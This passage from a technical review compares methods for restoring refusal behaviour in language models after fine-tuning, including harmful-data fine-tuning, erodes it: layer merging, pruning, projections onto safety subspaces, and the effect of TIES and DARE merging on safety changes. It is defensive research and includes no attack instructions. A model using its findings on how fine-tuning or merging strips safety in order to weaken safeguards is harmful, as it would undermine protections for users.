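On Llama-3.1-8B after GSM8K training, SafeMERGE cut unsafe answers on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 8.8%, while accuracy rose from 78.24% to 78.50%. Safe LoRA left 15.1% of answers unsafe, with an accuracy of 77.90%. SafeMERGE was less effective for Llama-2 on PubMedQA, where unsafe answers fell from 12.5% to 8.1%. The original model's rate was 5.0%, so about 40% of the increase from fine-tuning remained.

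In six of the eight main runs, the repaired model was safer on DirectHarm than the original model was before fine-tuning. On Qwen-2 with GSM8K, for example, the original gave unsafe answers 18.2% of the time and the repaired model 8.2%. Undoing the harm from fine-tuning would not normally make a model safer than the original, so the extra safety must come from the safety-tuned model, whose unsafe answer rate for Qwen-2 was as low as 6.8%.

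The useful range for the threshold $\tau$ was 0.6 to 0.8. Llama-3.1 did best at 0.75, Llama-2 at 0.7 and Qwen-2 at 0.65. Raising the threshold merges more layers, which improves safety and lowers task accuracy. To check the value for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, Djuhera and colleagues searched for a threshold on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The search gave about 0.7, and the test results agreed with the main ones.

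At these settings, SafeMERGE is only moderately selective. It merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1, and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Merging as few as eight layers substantially reduced unsafe answers.

Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that an update is orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. The algebra above supports only the orthogonal interpretation, because an update opposed to the safety direction gets the same score as one that points along it.

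They also tried picking layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

| Model (GSM8K) | Layers chosen by | Accuracy | Unsafe on DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | 78.24% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Euclidean distance | 42.10% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine similarity | 78.50% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | No repair | 70.13% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Euclidean distance | 45.30% | 15.8% |
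| Qwen-2-7B | Cosine similarity | 72.90% | 8.2% |

Distance grows with the size of an update, so it tends to select the layers that learned the most, and some loss of accuracy is expected. But 42.10% is more than 30 points below the 73.80% that Llama-3.1 scored before any GSM8K training, and losing the new skill can't explain that gap. The merge seems to have damaged the model's existing abilities, which makes this a poor comparison of the two measures.

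How the two updates were combined mattered less. DARE did about as well as the plain weighted average. TIES did slightly better on safety for Llama-2 on GSM8K, but in most other runs it moved the model's task score back towards its original value.

### Deleting the layers that fail

If replacing an update with $C\,\Delta W$ nearly deletes it, the update can simply be removed instead. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It computes the same $V$, measures the distance $d = \lVert\Delta W - P\,\Delta W\rVert_F$ between each update and its projection, and removes the LoRA update from the ten layers with the largest distances, which returns those layers to their aligned weights.

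Their score, E-DIEM, subtracts the average distance over all layers from $d$ and rescales the result by the spread of the distances. If the average and spread are the same for every layer, as the formulas suggest, these steps can't change the order, and the ten highest scores are just the ten largest distances. The method would then select layers by the same Euclidean distance that performed so badly in SafeMERGE. However, distance selected layers throughout the network, while Safe LoRA's cosine test mostly selected the first and last ones.

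Ao and colleagues also built a hybrid, Safe Replace LoRA, which picks layers by distance but projects them instead of deleting them. The experiment is more useful than most because it changes one thing at a time. The table gives the ASR after training on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA (cosine, project) | Safe Replace LoRA (distance, project) | Safe Pruning LoRA (distance, delete) |
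|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.22% | 25.32% | 8.57% | 6.73% | 6.92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.15% | 22.52% | 9.37% | 6.23% | 5.73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.62% | 23.52% | 9.40% | 9.07% | 8.85% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.26% | 70.46% | 33.56% | 29.65% | 25.64% |

Safe LoRA reduced the ASR by 13 to 37 points. Choosing layers the other way reduced it by a further 0.3 to 3.9 points. Deleting the update instead of projecting it changed the ASR by less than a point, except on Gemma, where deletion was 4 points better. Summary quality stayed within 2.5 points of the fine-tuned model in every case. These results suggest that most of the reduction came from removing the update from ten layers, and that projection added little beyond removal.

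Some details call for caution. Ao and colleagues give the projection in its exact form. If $V$ is invertible, this is the identity matrix, which would make every distance zero and the layers impossible to rank, so they evidently computed a different matrix. One of their harmfulness scores is 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1. And for Llama-2, deleting 20 layers gave a higher ASR (8.62%) than deleting 10 (6.92%), although deleting all of them would restore the original model and its 5.22%. Either the measurements are noisy or the effects of the layers aren't additive.

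### A test on newer models

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared these repairs on newer models in *CSULoRA*. They trained on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions mixed with 1,000 unsafe answers, and used default settings for the older methods ($\tau = 0.5$ for Safe LoRA and ten deleted layers for Safe Pruning LoRA). Their own method, CSULoRA, replaces the pass-or-fail test with gradual shrinking. The skill score is the average on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions.

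| | Llama-3.2-3B: ASR | Skill | Gemma-3-4B: ASR | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Fine-tuned | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.31% | 81.21% | 50.19% | 86.77% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

With the same threshold, Safe LoRA restored Gemma's safety almost completely but did nothing for Llama's. The threshold again seems to be the problem. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried $\tau = 0.35$, which projected very few layers and made almost no difference. They did not report results for higher thresholds, so a better-tuned Safe LoRA might have worked on Llama too. Deleting ten layers helped little on either model, perhaps because ten was too few for this much harmful data. Hsu and colleagues also had to repair more layers as the share of harmful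 data grew.

CSULoRA starts from the strongest directions of $V$, taking enough of them to cover 95% of its squared length. It does this for inputs as well as outputs, so it has a genuine projection on each side and avoids the identity problem. These split each update into four parts, according to whether a part lies inside the alignment directions on both sides, on one side only, or on neither. The part inside on both sides stays as it is. Every other part $b$ shrinks by the factor

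$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}},$$

where each $E$ is a squared length. If 10% of an update lies inside on both sides and 70% on neither, then $\lambda_b = 0.70/0.15 \approx 4.7$, and the 70% part keeps only 18% of its size.

This gave the lowest ASR on both models, although Llama lost about 40% of the skill it had gained. The results come from one random seed, and the answers were judged using a list of refusal phrases. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that $V$ is only a proxy for safety and may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other things the model learned.

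### Layer choice, shrinking and added safety

These methods choose certain layers and shrink the fine-tuning update there. SafeMERGE also adds safety training from another model. Most published comparisons vary several of these steps at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

The most useful control missing for Safe LoRA is a plain reduction of the update. One version would multiply the whole update by a constant, as averaging does, with the constant chosen to match Safe LoRA's ASR. If Safe LoRA kept more task skill than the scaled update, the advantage would come from its choice of layers. CSULoRA needs this control too, since it shrinks most of a typical update. Another version would delete the update from the same number of randomly chosen layers. Ao and colleagues come closest with their two ways of choosing layers, but both use $V$, so neither shows how well a random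 choice would do.

Shrinking the update probably matters less in SafeMERGE. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a failing layer loses only a fifth of its update, and in Llama-3.1 more than half of the layers lose nothing. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the safety-tuned model. SafeMERGE's lead over Safe LoRA then partly reflects its extra safety data, which Safe LoRA doesn't use. Adding a small share of the same safety LoRA to every layer would be a fairer baseline. Djuhera and colleagues merged all layers in their threshold sweep and found that this reduced accuracy, but merging a random half of the layers might also reduce it less.

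The safety-tuned model is tuned only on harmful requests with safe answers, so it could learn to refuse too readily, and merging would pass some of that on. Deleting layers doesn't carry this risk. Djuhera and colleagues found that general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed, but they didn't test for over-refusal.

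## Low-rank safety components and the test of whether they are specific to safety

A repair can target individual directions within each weight matrix rather than whole layers. Several methods assume that safety behaviour depends on only a small set of directions in weight space, called a safety subspace. If so, adding those directions back would restore refusal without changing task performance.

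### Rank and projection in a small example

Suppose that a safety vector changes one small weight matrix, with two inputs and two outputs, by

$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.1\\ 0.5 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the decomposition behind the analysis of Safe LoRA, splits this change into two parts with strengths 0.71 and 0.14:

$$\delta = 0.71\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+0.14\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\-0.71\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

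The strong part raises both outputs together whenever the first input is active. The weak part responds to the second input and pushes the outputs apart. The matrix has rank 2 because it has two parts. Their squared strengths are 0.50 and 0.02, so the strong part accounts for 96% of the matrix's squared length, which papers often call the energy. Dropping the weak part leaves a rank 1 matrix still close to the original.

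A projection does the same thing in one multiplication. With $u=(0.71,\,0.71)$ as the chosen output direction,

$$P=uu^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $k$ perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of $U$, the projection is $P=UU^\top$, and $I-P$ keeps everything that $P$ removes.

The directions can also be chosen without using $\delta$. If some other measurement selected only the first output, the projection would keep the top row of $\delta$ and delete the bottom row, leaving half of the energy. Choosing $k$ of $d$ directions at random keeps $k/d$ of the energy on average, so random directions are a natural baseline.

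### A learned mask over task vectors

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, look for the part of a task vector that damages safety by training a mask. Their method, subspace-oriented model fusion (SOMF), starts from the aligned model and one or more fine-tunes of it, with task vectors $\tau_i$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(m\odot\tau_i).$$

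The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and all the task vectors share the mask $m$. A 1 in the mask keeps the fine-tuned change to a weight, while a 0 returns that weight to its aligned value.

Each mask entry has a trainable number $w$, which gives a probability $\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$ of keeping the change. Training by gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, so the method uses a soft version,

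$$m=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w+\log\frac{u}{1-u}}{T}\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a low temperature $T$ pushes the result towards 0 or 1. DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers then adjusts $w$, while the model weights stay fixed. The finished mask can remain continuous or be rounded to a binary one.

Despite the name, SOMF doesn't look for a low-rank subspace. It selects individual weights, and what it keeps can have full rank.

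Yi and colleagues tested LoRA fine-tunes of WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and full fine-tunes of TinyLlama-1.1B. Both models first received DPO safety training, then training in Chinese, Hindi, English, code or mathematics. GPT-3.5 compared each answer to a harmful question with the base model's answer. The safety scores are apparently the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, since some are negative. The table shows their average over the five fine-tunes and the mathematics model's accuracy on GSM8K.

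| | WizardLM: CatQA | BeaverTails | GSM8K | TinyLlama: CatQA | BeaverTails | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 76.2 | 52.8 | 8.7% | 33.8 | 46.8 | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 37.2 | 8.2 | 10.3% | 20.3 | 29.4 | 15.1% |
| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 | 7.1% | 39.1 | 46.1 | 2.9% |
| SOMF, continuous mask | 70.1 | 28.3 | 12.2% | 46.5 | 38.7 | 15.5% |
| SOMF, binary mask | 77.1 | 33.6 | 10.5% | 43.5 | 44.4 | 15.2% |

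Both masks made WizardLM much safer than RESTA did. On TinyLlama, the comparison is closer than it looks in the paper, which seems to have swapped the BeaverTails averages for RESTA and the binary mask. The five separate scores average 46.1 for RESTA and 44.4 for the binary mask. But RESTA erased almost all of TinyLlama's gain in mathematics, and the masks kept it.

SOMF also worked on merged models. When Yi and colleagues averaged four WizardLM fine-tunes, the merged model scored 38.5 on CatQA, and a binary mask raised the score to 82.6. The binary mask lowered GSM8K accuracy from 11.3% to 8.2%, while a continuous mask raised it slightly from 11.3% to 11.8%.

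SOMF trains the mask on safety data, with one parameter for every entry of the task vector, so it is a restricted kind of safety training. Its success doesn't show that the reset weights are specific to safety, since resetting the same number of random weights might also have helped. The closest control is DARE, which raised WizardLM's CatQA score only to 39.8. But DARE also scales up the entries it keeps, so a random mask without this scaling would be a fairer test.

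### LSSF

*LSSF* adds back only part of a safety vector. It chooses that part by looking at what the aligned model computes when it refuses:

1. Make a safety vector from a compliant copy of the aligned model, fine-tuned on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. Run 128 harmful questions, together with the aligned model's refusals, through the aligned model. For each weight matrix $W$, collect the outputs $Z=WX$, where each column of $X$ is the input at one token, and standardise each column of $Z$.
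3. Apply SVD to $Z$. This gives output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in order of strength, with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$
4. Choose how many of these directions, $r$, to keep for this matrix.
5. Project the matrix's part of the safety vector, $\delta_W$, onto the chosen directions and add the result to the fine-tuned weights:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{tuned}}+P\,\delta_W,\qquad P=U_rU_r^\top .$$

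Step 4 uses the entropy of the singular values. Let $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ be the share of the energy in direction $i$. The method keeps the smallest $r$ for which

$$\frac{-\sum_{i\le r}p_i\log p_i}{-\sum_{i\le n}p_i\log p_i}>\eta .$$

With three directions that hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the energy, the strongest accounts for only 31% of the entropy and the first two for 71%. A threshold of $\eta=0.9$ therefore keeps all three, although the first two already hold 90% of the energy. Because the rule tends to keep weak directions, a "low-rank" component can still include many directions. At this threshold, the shares of directions kept in the query and value matrices of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than 30%. If that difference is in percentage points, at least one of the two matrices keeps over 300 directions.

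LSSF can amplify the leading directions of the safety vector as well as filter it. It multiplies $u_1$ by a weight $\alpha_1$, with smaller weights for later directions, down to 1 for the last. Each direction appears twice in $UU^\top$, so LSSF scales each component by the square of its weight. The experiments on different sizes of Qwen2.5 used $\alpha_1=1.5$, which multiplies the strongest component of the safety vector by 2.25.

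The paper tests LSSF on fine-tunes whose training data included harmful examples. The AG's News and Yahoo Answers models were fine-tuned with LoRA, and their task score is accuracy. The medical models were fully fine-tuned on Chinese medical dialogues, and their task score is overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L). The safety measure, which the paper calls a refusal rate, is the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labels safe.

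| Model and task | Task: fine-tuned | LSSF | AdvBench: fine-tuned | LSSF | CatQA: fine-tuned | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG's News | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG's News | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
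| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The results are excellent, especially on the Llama classifiers, where RESTA had done a lot of damage. Using more than 64 calibration questions made little difference. With only 16, the Llama model for Yahoo Answers still gave safe answers to at least 93% of the questions in every test set, but its accuracy was 54% instead of 64%.

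Another experiment gives better evidence that the projection separates safety from other things. The researchers trained the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its share of safe answers on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 81.7 to 35.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. When the researchers added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model, it also reached 98% on AdvBench, and it scored 68.5 on BBH and 81.9 on IFEval. Its scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed at or slightly above their original levels.

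So the discarded part of this safety vector caused nearly all of the damage and apparently contributed little to safety. The paper doesn't test whether the projection increases over-refusal, and it has no control with random directions or directions from harmless prompts. It compares the projection with DARE, which left BBH at 20.0, but DARE preserves the average change, so this comparison doesn't test filtering.

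The paper also offers a proof that the projection leaves out the part of the vector that suppresses general ability. It argues that this part can't be a main component of the activations on harmful prompts because it has no effect on safety. But SVD ranks directions by how much activity they carry, regardless of what that activity does. Some of the strongest directions could therefore reflect the grammar, subject matter or tone of the harmful questions and polite refusals.

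### Protecting directions during training

Other methods protect similar directions during fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the LoRA update by $I-UU^\top$, where $U$ holds the 32 strongest output directions on harmful prompts, so the update can't change the output along those directions. After training on Alpaca with SaLoRA, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.5% of AdvBench test prompts, compared with 23.7% after ordinary LoRA. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GuardSpace, which projects the update on the input side instead, onto the null space of the activations on harmful prompts. This null space consists of the input directions in which those activations have no component. When a tenth of the GSM8K training data was harmful, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time with GuardSpace and 52.0% without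 the projection.

In practice, this protection is approximate. GuardSpace uses 520 prompts, whose thousands of tokens would normally use all 4,096 input directions to some degree. An exact null space would be empty and the model could learn nothing, so the method must be treating weakly used directions as unused. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly keeps directions with small eigenvalues. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that SaLoRA preserved refusals well under harmless training, but when 5% of the data was harmful, the ASR was 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, against 94–96% for ordinary LoRA.

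*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that even if the first updates in training avoid safety directions, the curvature of the task loss can steer later updates towards them. A fixed projection stops the weights from moving along certain directions, but other directions may become important for refusal as the model changes.

### Projecting fine-tuning updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the main directions of safety training are specific to safety. They subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took the strongest output directions of the difference. They also trained some base models only on safe answers, so that the difference would reflect less general helpfulness.

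They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 mathematics problems (useful training), on 4,000 harmful questions and answers (harmful training), or on a mixture with 20% harmful data (contaminated training). A projection $P$ onto the top directions splits the resulting update $\Delta$ in two:

$$\Delta=P\Delta+(I-P)\Delta .$$

Keeping only $P\Delta$ tests what an update can do inside the supposed safety subspace, and keeping only $(I-P)\Delta$ tests what happens when a defence removes that part. The control experiments repeated these tests with randomly chosen singular directions of the same weight difference, and with the top directions of a random matrix.

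The share of the update's energy inside the subspace grew linearly with the number of directions, for both useful and harmful updates and for random directions. Harmful training therefore did not concentrate in the main directions of alignment.

However, equal energy did not produce equal effects. The next table compares keeping the part of each update in the top half of the directions with keeping the part in a random half. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after useful training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average grade on AdvBench after harmful training, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

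| Model | Accuracy: aligned | Full update | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness: aligned | Full update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% | 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% | 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% | 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
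| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

The top half beat the random half on both measures in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions where changing the weights has a large effect, whether the training is useful or harmful.

They describe the two effects as equal, which is a little too strong. Averaged over the five models, the top half kept 47% of the gain in accuracy and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random half kept about a third of each. The gap was widest in Llama-2, where the top half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half kept 21%. But this difference almost vanished with contaminated training, where Llama-2's harmfulness was 2.15 with the top half and 2.09 with a random half. These directions may be weakly linked to safety, but that link would be a poor basis for a defence.

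When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top alignment directions from the contaminated updates, both accuracy and harmfulness fell. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster, so removing the alignment directions was a worse defence than removing random ones.

Removing random directions worked fairly well as a repair on its own. Deleting a random half of the contaminated update undid 71–87% of the rise in harmfulness across the five models and kept 25–60% of the gain in accuracy. This resembles averaging a fine-tuned model with its original, which also shrinks the update. A projection method could get much of its benefit from shrinking the update, whichever directions it uses.

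The main result held up in several checks. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point and the models refused only 3–6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so neither lost ability nor over-refusal explains the lower harmfulness. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B did not separate safety from mathematics at any layer. A Llama-3.2-1B model with DPO safety training showed the same pattern.

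### Overlap between weight changes and between activations

The projections tested directions from only two kinds of weight difference, so safety might still have a subspace of its own somewhere else. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main output directions of two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, the overlap is

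$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)} .$$

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$.

If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should overlap strongly, since one builds refusal and the other destroys it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but alignment and harmful training were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, useful and harmful training overlapped most. This could partly reflect how the researchers made the updates, because useful and harmful training both started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while alignment was a different and much longer process. But that doesn't explain the models trained only on safe answers, where safety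 training overlapped most with mathematics training.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics problems. They conclude from this and the other tests that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

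The activation result doesn't support that conclusion, because a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without representing them in a separate subspace. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts were points on a sheet of paper, with one group on the left and the other on the right. Both groups would spread over the same two dimensions, so their subspaces would overlap completely, but a straight line could still separate them. Cao and colleagues' linear readout did separate the two groups in every fine-tuned model.

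Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some activation directions in a given model strongly influence refusal, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that one can edit without affecting anything else.

### Why low rank is weak evidence of specificity

A small number of directions can restore safety, which may seem to favour the other side. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models by training them for ten passes on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 95.5%, and the repair reduced this to 0%. Mistral-7B went from 98.5% to 16.4%, below its original 23.6%. For models fine-tuned on GSM8K data mixed with harmful examples, the repair changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

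They explain this by the gradient of the safety example, the change in the weights that most quickly makes the refusal more likely. It has low rank, and its main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. The low rank is partly automatic. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over the tokens of the example,

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t x_t^\top ,$$

where $x_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. Each term has rank one, so the rank can't exceed the number of tokens $T$. A question and answer with 30 tokens would give a gradient of rank 30 at most, even if they were about cooking. The opposition to harmful training is more informative, since it helps to explain why such a small correction works.

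Low rank is common in activations too. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) measured the effective rank of several contrasts as a share of all dimensions. It was about 0.8–1.0% for English versus French and for questions versus statements, only two to three times the value for safety. Most concepts that a model represents linearly would probably pass the same test.

Using more directions may also make an edit less specific. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) removed the refusal component from vectors that steer other behaviours. Removing a single direction preserved the intended behaviour best, while removing four or eight also removed parts of that behaviour. LSSF may keep hundreds of directions per matrix, but it uses them to select from a safety vector, so the extra directions make the edit less specific only to the extent that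 this vector contains unwanted changes along them.

### Whether repair needs a safety-specific subspace

*LSSF* and Ponkshe and colleagues reach opposite conclusions, but they tested different things. LSSF derives directions from activations on harmful prompts and uses them to decide which part of a safety vector to add. Ponkshe and colleagues derive directions from weight differences and use them to decide which part of a fine-tuning update to keep. Their results are strong evidence against methods that filter fine-tuning updates using aligned minus base weights, such as Safe LoRA. They are much weaker evidence against LSSF, because a direction can be very active during refusals and still be a minor part of the weight change from alignment.

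Both sides also work only with output directions, but the specific part of a safety change could lie in its inputs, where projections onto output directions would not detect it. In the small example at the start of this section, suppose the first input is active only when a request is harmful. The strong part of the safety vector then affects only harmful requests, even if the whole model uses the outputs it writes to. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found something similar in models trained on synthetic data. Safety training made small changes to the weights that specifically sent unsafe inputs into the weights' null space.

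A repair can succeed without a subspace that is specific to safety. As with RESTA, the harm that adding the projected vector $e=P\delta$ does to each task depends on how sensitive the task is to a change in that direction. The repair succeeds if $e$ restores refusal and does little harm to the tasks that the user cares about. To be specific to safety, $e$ would also have to leave almost every other behaviour unchanged. For example, a change that restored refusal but ruined the model's poetry would be a good repair for a news classifier, even though it wouldn't be specific to safety.

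For this reason, LSSF's results on AG's News and Yahoo Answers show only that it is a good repair. The jailbreak experiment comes closer to showing that the component is specific to safety, because it also tests reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction-following. However, it uses only one model and does not test over-refusal.

A better experiment would keep the safety vector and the fine-tuned models fixed, and change only the source of the directions for the projection.

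| Source of the directions | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Harmful questions with refusals | LSSF as published |
| Harmless questions on the same subjects, with helpful answers | Whether subject matter and general activity are enough |
| Harmless questions with refusals | Whether the wording of a refusal is enough |
| Random directions | Whether any filtering of the vector would do |

The experimenter should keep the same number of directions in each projection and scale the projected vectors to the same length. Varying the coefficient would then give a safety–utility frontier for each source, evaluated on XSTest and a wide range of tasks as well as the fine-tuning task. In a separate test, the experimenter should add the part that each projection removes. If LSSF's directions are specific to safety, the part its projection removes should restore little refusal.

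*Fora* (2026), which uses activations to protect skills such as translation during fine-tuning, plans a comparison with random directions of the same rank. Some newer methods already choose directions partly by contrast with harmless prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) gives extra weight to the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless inputs. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that raw activations mix too many meanings, so it first uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a larger number of simpler features.

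If only the directions from harmful questions gave a good frontier, LSSF would have found something close to a safety subspace, at least for that vector and those tasks. If directions from harmless questions worked equally well, LSSF would still be a useful repair, but its advantage over RESTA would come from keeping changes along highly active directions and discarding the rest.

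## What averaging, TIES and DARE do to safety changes

Most people who merge models want to combine skills rather than repair safety, so they usually choose a general-purpose method, which treats safety training like any other change in the weights. Averaging shrinks every change, while TIES and DARE delete most of each task vector before combining them, so that the changes interfere less. If refusal depends on changes that these methods shrink or delete, the merged model may answer requests that one of the original models refused.

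### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace the losses from averaging to two causes. An important change in one model gets averaged with unimportant changes in the others, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute value, often the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
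3. Merge: average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

If $\hat\tau_t^p$ is the trimmed change that model $t$ makes to weight $p$, and $A^p$ is the set of models whose change has the elected sign, then

$$\gamma^p=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_t \hat\tau_t^p\Big),\qquad \tau_{\text{merged}}^p=\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{t\in A^p}\hat\tau_t^p .$$

The last step is to multiply the merged vector by a scaling coefficient and add it to the shared starting checkpoint.

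TIES trims each task vector by ranking its entries only against each other, so a safety vector made of tiny changes keeps the same share of its entries as a mathematics vector made of large ones. Size starts to matter when TIES then chooses a sign for each parameter, because it picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across the vectors.

Yadav and colleagues justify trimming with a test on eleven language tasks, in which keeping only the top 20% of entries worked about as well as keeping the full vector. Performance fell steadily as more of those entries had their signs reversed, while reversing the signs of the other 80% had little effect. None of the eleven tasks involved refusing harmful requests.

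### A worked example

Suppose safety training and mathematics training change the same five weights, and TIES keeps the three largest entries of each vector by magnitude. The norm of the mathematics vector is about 15 times that of the safety vector.

| Weight | Safety change | Mathematics change | Plain average | TIES | What TIES does to the safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.020 | +0.30 | +0.160 | +0.16 | Dilutes it |
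| 2 | −0.015 | +0.25 | +0.118 | +0.25 | Outvotes it |
| 3 | +0.030 | −0.20 | −0.085 | +0.03 | Keeps it in full |
| 4 | +0.010 | +0.05 | +0.030 | 0 | Trims it |
| 5 | +0.002 | +0.40 | +0.201 | +0.40 | Trims it |

Both changes to the first weight are positive, so TIES averages them. The safety change contributes only 0.01 to the merged change of 0.16, which moves the weight eight times as far as safety training did. The changes to the second weight have opposite signs, so TIES keeps the mathematics change, which is larger, and discards the safety change.

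The third weight shows the benefit of trimming each vector separately. TIES removes the mathematics change of −0.20, because that vector has three larger entries, and keeps the safety change of 0.03. Plain averaging would have moved this weight in the wrong direction. If TIES had instead ranked all ten entries together and kept the top six, the 0.03 on this weight would have been the only safety entry left. The −0.20 would also have remained and determined the sign.

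Averaging halves every safety change without deleting any, and adds half of a much larger mathematics change. In this example, the result points slightly away from the safety vector overall.

### DARE

DARE stands for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each entry $\delta_i$ of a task vector at random with probability $p$, and divide the surviving entries by $1-p$:

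$$\hat\delta_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p,\\ \delta_i/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

DARE drops changes at random, regardless of their size. With $p=0.8$, the smallest safety change in the example (0.002) has the same one-in-five chance of surviving as the largest mathematics change (0.40), and DARE multiplies whichever changes survive by five. It does not resolve sign conflicts, so users combine it with another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES.

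The rescaling leaves the average change as it was:

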